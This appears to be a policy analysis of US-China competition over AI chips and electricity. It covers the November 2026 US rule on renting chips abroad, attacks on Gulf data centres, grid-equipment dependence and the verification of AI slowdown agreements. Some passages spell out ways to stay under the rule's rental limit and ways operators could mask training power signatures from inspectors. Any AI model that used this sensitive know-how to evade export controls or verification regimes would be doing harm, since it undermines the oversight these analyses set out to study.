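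Alibaba and ByteDance moved much of their training to the region after Washington tightened its controls in April 2025, TechSpot reports, citing the Financial Times. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that both seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips there. They could also rent chips in the United States, but probably prefer not to because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily there.

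Other Chinese developers seem to depend on Nvidia too. Business Standard reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States doesn't allow sales of those chips to China, so the companies must have rented them or used smuggled ones.

Malaysia has gained the most from this demand. Sixteen of its 27 new data centres are in Johor, the state next to Singapore, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which summarises a Deutsche Welle report. Alibaba Cloud has six data centres in the country. Chinese cloud companies are also expanding in Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

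IFP expected rented chips abroad to make up about 24% of China's AI compute by the end of 2026, with three quarters of them in South-East Asia. Such estimates are uncertain because cloud providers don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains.

These chips use little power by national standards. IFP puts the rented total at about 1 million H100e, which would draw 1.2 GW at the American average of 1.2 kW each. Huawei chips with the same compute would draw about 2.5 GW in China. China could supply that from a few weeks' growth in its firm capacity, but Huawei would need more than a year to make the chips.

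### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict these rentals. It was an "interim final rule", so it took effect three days later, while the public still has 60 days to comment. The text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes three main changes:

- Companies need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes foreign subsidiaries of those companies.
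- Companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.
- Foreign factories that make or package advanced chips have fewer ways to show that a chip doesn't need a licence. ChinaTalk reports that this closes a route by which factories could certify chips for Chinese designers themselves.

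The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which together draw only about 1 MW.

The limit affects training far more than inference. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take about ten years to do the 10²⁶ calculations in a recent frontier training run. Even at 10% utilisation, the same chips could produce about 65 million short chatbot responses a day, assuming 10¹⁴ calculations each. AI agents would use up the capacity much faster.

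A Chinese company can't avoid the limit by training a model across many small data centres, because sites that share work over a network count as one. But it could rent separate clusters for inference, as long as each stayed below the limit and the provider ran them independently.

The licence requirement for remote access depends on who receives the computing power. If an Indonesian bank rents chips in Johor to run a Chinese open-weight model for itself, no Chinese company receives computing power, so the requirement shouldn't apply. Chinese models can therefore keep gaining users on American chips even if their developers can no longer rent those chips.

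Recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for TikTok users, are exempt because BIS doesn't consider them a comparable security threat. This exemption may be hard to police because the same chips can run a recommendation system one week and train a language model the next, so the data centre's operator has to know what its customer is doing.

The rule also applies when a data centre that already has the chips starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may lose access to future American chips. BIS will decide case by case, and ChinaTalk points out that the rule gives no criteria.

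BIS maintains that the 2023 rule already banned these rentals, a claim that surprised many companies. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's account of the earlier law "contestable". If the bureau is right, data centres could face penalties for business they believed was legal.

The rule still doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Enforcement is the larger uncertainty. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion, but ChinaTalk considers it an open question whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

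### What the rule could cost Chinese developers

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data-centre plans abroad.

Smaller developers may also have to wait longer between models. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with the company who says the interval could grow to more than a year if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute. Zhipu (Z.ai) expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could push the release into 2027. The model was already behind schedule, so the rule may explain only part of the delay.

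ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would extend the US lead by about six months, and IFP's figures support this. IFP projects that compute inside China will grow from 3.6 million H100e to about 6 million by the end of 2027, or roughly 200,000 a month, so losing 1 million rented H100e would cancel about five months of growth. By the end of 2027 the rented total would have reached 2.8 million, equal to more than a year of growth.

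The effect on the best models could be larger, because rented chips are often newer and sit in bigger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Analysts cited by Lin expect Huawei's systems to fill only part of the gap by 2027.

The rule has already slowed construction in South-East Asia. Lenders have delayed or added reviews to four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Bloomberg, cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). None had been cancelled by late November. Most analysts expect Malaysia to suffer the largest losses, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

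American companies could benefit if this leaves sites and power available, since they don't need a licence to send chips to their own data centres in the five countries. Morgan Stanley's estimate that Asia could take 5 GW of the American shortfall predates the rule.

### The Gulf after the war in Iran

The Gulf states have cheap energy, money to invest and governments that want AI data centres. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the largest plan, a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and its partners plan to use 1 GW of it for a project called Stargate UAE. Chinese companies also operate in the region. Alibaba Cloud, for example, has data centres in Dubai.

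The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 exposed the main risk of building data centres in the Gulf. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target such sites to harm their rivals. A gigawatt campus holds equipment worth tens of billions of dollars, and a company can't quickly move its computing elsewhere if other sites are full.

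The war also brought the UAE closer to the United States. In July the Commerce Department eased its export controls on the UAE, partly in recognition of its support for the American campaign. The department also allowed the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without individual licences (BIS, 2026). In return, the UAE reaffirmed that it would match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

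The November rule keeps this arrangement for approved buyers and requires a licence for others in the UAE, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The limit on renting to Chinese companies applies there too. American companies and their approved partners can therefore still use Gulf electricity to run Nvidia chips, if they accept the risk of another attack and the cost of protecting against it.

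## What the energy difference means for strategy and policy

The US government can help companies get power at home, keep advanced chips from China, or do both. Chinese planners hope that cheap electricity will make up for the chips their companies can't buy. Each of these policies has backers who would profit from it.

### The case for more American power

OpenAI wants the government to treat electricity as a strategic asset. Besides OpenAI's target of 100 GW of new capacity a year, Lehane proposed extending the tax credit for chip factories to transformers, the special steel inside them, AI servers and AI data centres. In the letter, he also asked for a national reserve of copper, aluminium and processed rare earths, modelled on the oil reserve, and for stronger federal powers to approve power lines between states. One such line in the Midwest, Cardinal-Hickory Creek, took 13 years to complete.

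Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, similarly warned Congress that without modernisation the energy system would become "the Achilles heel of our AI ambitions" (*Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, 2025). At the hearing, he said the country needed another 90 GW, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025). That is nearly as much as all American nuclear plants can produce.

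A lack of power does hold back American AI, and the United States can fix it without anyone else's agreement. But a target for total capacity is a poor measure of whether the shortage has been fixed. Developers already plan to add 86 GW in 2026, close to OpenAI's target of 100 GW a year, yet those plants would produce only about 19 GW on average, and only 6.3 GW of the new capacity is gas-fired. Even if the country reached 100 GW a year, data centres could still be waiting for substations. Lehane's proposals on power lines, and on faster connections for customers who can cut their demand, address that problem more directly.

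OpenAI would benefit from most of this. It had announced nearly 7 GW of Stargate sites when it sent the letter, and the wider tax credit would cover data centres like these. Schmidt has since co-founded Bolt Data & Energy, which plans data-centre campuses in West Texas.

### The case for chip controls

McGuire argues that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States clearly leads, while China is equal or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. On this view, selling chips to China would give away the US advantage.

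McGuire estimates that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in a year, China would gain more compute than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000. A site with that many H200s would need about 1 GW, less than Envision plans for its Galaxy campus. It would have about two thirds of the compute of Colossus 2, and no known Chinese site comes close to that today.

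Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that weak controls could let data centres for frontier training move overseas, as solar panel and battery manufacturing did (Clark, 2025). The comparison is only partly convincing. Low costs helped China win the solar industry, but most of the cost of an AI data centre is equipment that sells for similar prices everywhere. Cheap land and power would attract few frontier training sites to China if chips were not available there.

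Anthropic has a commercial interest in the export controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. It credits them with helping to protect the democracies' lead in compute. Nvidia has the opposite interest, since every licence to export to China could lead to sales. Huawei also gains from the controls on finished chips, because they keep its strongest competitor out of its home market.

The Washington think tank IFP supports limiting exports, and in August 2026 it also recommended that Congress make sure companies can build data centres in the United States.

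### Building with allies

In a June 2026 Carnegie paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues favour spreading data centres across friendly democracies. They modelled the lifetime value of a 100 MW data centre in ten countries. For an American site, a one-year delay costs about $550 million, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. A typical project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

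The paper also argues that the allies together have enough electricity to match China. On rough 2025 figures, the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Britain and Australia generated about 10,000 TWh, slightly less than China's 10,575 TWh. Adding India brings the total to about 12,000 TWh.

This total is of limited use, because a Japanese power station can't supply a data centre in Virginia. An ally helps only if it can connect new data centres quickly, which Ireland and the Netherlands can't. Canada's hydropower and the Nordic countries' wind are more useful, though even Finland has congested lines. The Gulf states approve projects quickly, but they generated only about 800 TWh in 2023, less than half as much as India.

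American cloud companies and Nvidia would gain from having more places to install chips. Host governments would gain tax revenue and some influence over how companies use the sites, but they would not control the models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments should offer fast approvals instead of cheap electricity, since a data centre that opens on time is profitable without a subsidy.

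### The Chinese case for cheap power

Lin Boqiang, who heads an energy policy institute at Xiamen University, believes cheap and plentiful power may give China "a critical workaround" for American chip sanctions, Zheng reports in the state newspaper China Daily.

Lin is right that China can easily generate the extra electricity that inefficient chips need. But electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips, and matching even one 1 GW American site would take more chips than Huawei will make in 2026.

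The workaround would become more realistic if Chinese factories solved their memory shortage. Until then, the main beneficiaries are Huawei, whose customers get subsidised electricity, and the companies that build the power system, which will share in a planned 5 trillion yuan of grid investment over five years.

### How chip controls and power interact

The value of an extra chip or gigawatt depends on what a country already has. The table applies the two-limit model of chips and power to the end of 2026.

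| Change | Effect in China | Effect in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW more power for AI | none while chips are short | up to 830,000 H100e |
| 1 million more H200s | about 1 million H100e, using 1.3 GW | little until more sites have power |

As long as the chip export controls hold, China can't use most of its spare power for AI compute. Chip exports to China would let it use that power. In the model, China has about 3 GW of unused AI power, enough to run more than 2 million H200s without opening another data centre.

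The American power shortage strengthens the commercial case for exporting chips to China, because Nvidia could sell chips there that its American customers lack the power to run. The same chips would add more to Chinese AI than to American AI, so the shortage also increases the strategic harm to the United States from exporting them.

Building power in the United States or allied countries gives Nvidia other customers for those chips, so export controls and new power construction work better together. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* makes this argument, describing export controls as "time-buying tools" that need a domestic building programme alongside them. The November 2026 rule on remote access supports the controls by limiting the computing capacity Chinese companies can rent abroad.

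### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics of chip controls usually argue that they push China to make its own chips. CSIS accepts much of this argument, and expects the controls to weaken over time from "hard stops" into "cost taxes" as Chinese companies learn to work with larger clusters of weaker chips.

China was pursuing self-reliance in chips before the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022. It has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. Relaxing the restrictions hasn't changed its course. After Washington agreed to allow H200 sales, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Beijing was already "all-in" on making its own semiconductors.

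Export controls on finished chips probably help Huawei. Chinese developers have had to fix the problems in its software, and Chinese designs now have most of the home market. But Huawei already sells nearly everything it can make. Competition from Nvidia might lower its prices and investment, but it wouldn't reduce output much while memory supply limits production. The controls on memory and lithography machines make self-reliance harder because they restrict what Chinese factories can produce.

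In McGuire's two-year scenario, Nvidia sells China 7.5 million H200s. By a rough calculation, withholding them would backfire and leave China with more chips only if it led Chinese factories to make over 7.5 million extra H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million in 2028 if it relies on Chinese memory. At that rate, the extra production would take more than seven years. At the rate in Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, it would take five to eight months.

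The controls could therefore backfire if they brought that optimistic case forward by a year. There is little sign of this so far, because Huawei's share of the two companies' combined output is falling. Chips also lose value quickly, so a million H200s today are worth more to a developer than a million equivalent chips will be in 2030.

### Dependence on Chinese grid equipment

The United States imports most of its large transformers, and Chinese factories make many of the critical parts. Wen Yonggang, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the US depends heavily on foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. Zheng reports that China's transformer exports rose by more than 20% in 2025, to 60 billion yuan ($8.7 billion).

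If China stopped exporting transformers, it would mainly threaten the growth of American data centres. Transformers already installed would keep working for decades, and existing data centres would stay on, but new ones would take longer to connect and damaged transformers would be harder to replace. OpenAI's slogan that electrons are "the new oil" is misleading on this point, because a country that loses its oil imports soon runs short of fuel.

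Some ways of avoiding the grid queue increase dependence on Chinese equipment. Solar panels with batteries are often the fastest source of power for a new site, and Schmidt warned that China's dominance in making panels, wind turbines and batteries gives it "significant global leverage". American developers planned to add 24 GW of batteries in 2026. A tariff war or export ban could delay many of these projects, even if the sites never connect to the grid.

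Inverters, which convert direct current from panels and batteries into the grid's alternating current, might be vulnerable to remote shutdown because many connect to the internet so that manufacturers can update them. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and didn't establish what the devices were for. Off-grid sites that run on direct current could avoid inverters, but they would still need batteries and electronic converters.

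### Attacks on data centres and their power

The drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March 2026 showed that data centres have become military targets. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that a month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other companies as possible targets and threatened the $30 billion Stargate site in the UAE. Iran didn't carry out the threat against Stargate.

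Clancy and Naugle, researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, model how rival states might compete over AI. A country can try to increase its own supply of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, or reduce its rival's. Ways to reduce a rival's supply include physical strikes, cyberattacks, and influence campaigns that stir up local opposition to power projects. The model has no numbers yet, so it can't indicate which of these would do the most damage.

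Power supply is a weak point because a campus with thousands of servers may depend on a few large transformers, and replacements can take years to arrive. Operators can reduce the risk by installing on-site generators, keeping spare transformers, and spreading the same computing over several regions.

Insurance prices give some idea of the cost of the threat. After the war with Iran began, $100 million of cover in the Gulf cost about $5 million, 19 times as much as before, according to an estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. They assume a much lower premium, 1% of capital costs a year, in their scenario of a long war. For a 1 GW site worth $38 billion, even that would come to $380 million a year, nearly as much as the site would save from electricity 5 cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour.

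China's computing is also becoming more concentrated, especially around Ulanqab and Horinger. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more extreme case. In it, the Chinese government brings its leading AI researchers together in mid-2026 and begins sending most new chips to a megacluster beside the Tianwan nuclear plant, on the coast of Jiangsu province. American officials later consider attacking Chinese data centres.

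AI 2027 imagines a large Chinese AI cluster at the Tianwan nuclear plant. No such cluster is known to exist, but the scenario gave China about 12% of the world's AI compute, which is close to current estimates, and correctly treated chips as the main limit. Tianwan's seven reactors have a capacity of nearly 8 GW. At 2.5 kW per H100-equivalent, they could power about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, almost all the AI chips in China. Putting the chips there would make it easy to supply them with power, but the site would also be easy to find.

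### What compute adds to military power

A government with domestic data centres can train and run military models without exposing its data to a foreign provider or risking being cut off in a crisis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make this argument for domestic compute, and it also applies to intelligence work.

It is much less clear how many chips a military needs. Clancy and Naugle assume, without testing it, that AI will become an instrument of national power, and they measure that power partly by a country's total compute. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military dominance, and why arguments about such a lead pay so little attention to manufacturing and energy. A country at war also needs electricity to make weapons and run its factories, and China's power supply could matter more for that than for its data centres.

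### What electricity use can reveal

Governments that agreed to slow AI development would want to check that the others were complying. Satellite images can reveal gigawatt data centres by their heat, cooling systems and substations, and show roughly how much power each site can use.

Estimating a data center's compute is harder because inspectors would have to know which chips were inside. If Huawei's Horinger site used chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it would have 2.5 times as much compute on the same power.

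Power use is also little help in working out what the chips are doing. A 1 GW site full of H100s could spend four days on a frontier training run and the rest of the year answering users' questions, and the difference would barely show in its electricity bill. Training has a distinctive pattern of power use, but operators can smooth out its sudden jumps with batteries and make inference look steadier by filling quiet hours with other work.

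For this reason, proposals for an agreement rely mainly on tracking chips and inspecting data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would verify compliance by tracking AI chips. It acknowledges that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

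*AI 2040*, a plan from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a US-China deal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Verification equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. AI Futures Project believes a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with declared projects.

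That is probably true, but in China the remaining 1% would be about 36,000 H100e, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 80 days if the chips worked together at 40% utilisation. They would need only 90 MW and could be spread among ordinary data centres. Enforcing an agreement that caps training at or below today's level would therefore require finding sites much smaller than those satellites can identify.

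The first declaration would also be difficult to check. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million H100e, more than a third of all the compute in China. That many chips would need around 1.6 GW, so comparing a country's declared chips with its data centres' electricity records could help inspectors.

### How the 2026 pacing proposals treat China

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that one obstacle is the widespread belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and that some experts want a deal like those on nuclear weapons.

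In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, limits that companies in democracies would agree on, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He also asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

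The plan combines a slowdown with chip controls, perhaps because a slowdown alone could use up the US lead over China. Amodei wrote in November that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same essay proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next. If China didn't slow down at all, two to six such waits would use up the lead. ChinaTalk expects the November rule to add six months to the lead, enough for two or three more waits.

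If the United States limited its frontier AI development, China might slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. It suggests that the United States could loosen its limits if China sped up. The argument is strongest if Chinese developers depend on American models, but nobody outside those companies can measure that dependence well.

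The Chinese government sees the plan as an attempt to hold the country back. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of "fearmongering", according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily called the proposal a response to Chinese competition but also said the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute.

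President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. The two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but still called for "holding the line on export controls". IFP wants the two countries to use their talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, which would be useful even if neither is ready to sign one.

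### Would spare power let China resume faster?

Under most current proposals for an AI agreement, a large power surplus would do little to help a country restart AI development sooner if the agreement collapsed, because the chips would never have stopped running. One option from the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research. If the rules ended, companies could switch the same chips back to training within days, using the same electricity.

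Spare power would matter more if an agreement stopped companies from installing chips while factories kept making them. After two years, China would have a stockpile of about 2.2 million H100e at its 2026 rate of production. Running it would take 5.5 GW, which China could probably supply quickly. But the United States would need only about 2 GW to run the same amount of compute on chips like those at Colossus 2, and it could find that much even with crowded grids.

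But if a slowdown lasted until 2040, China might have its own advanced lithography machines well before then. If China also solved its memory shortage, it could make tens of millions of chips a year and would have the power to run many of them.

This adds to a problem Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees in the plan. China would want time to catch up, the concession Washington would be least willing to make. American negotiators could largely ignore China's electricity when discussing a 90-day wait, but not a pause of ten years or more.
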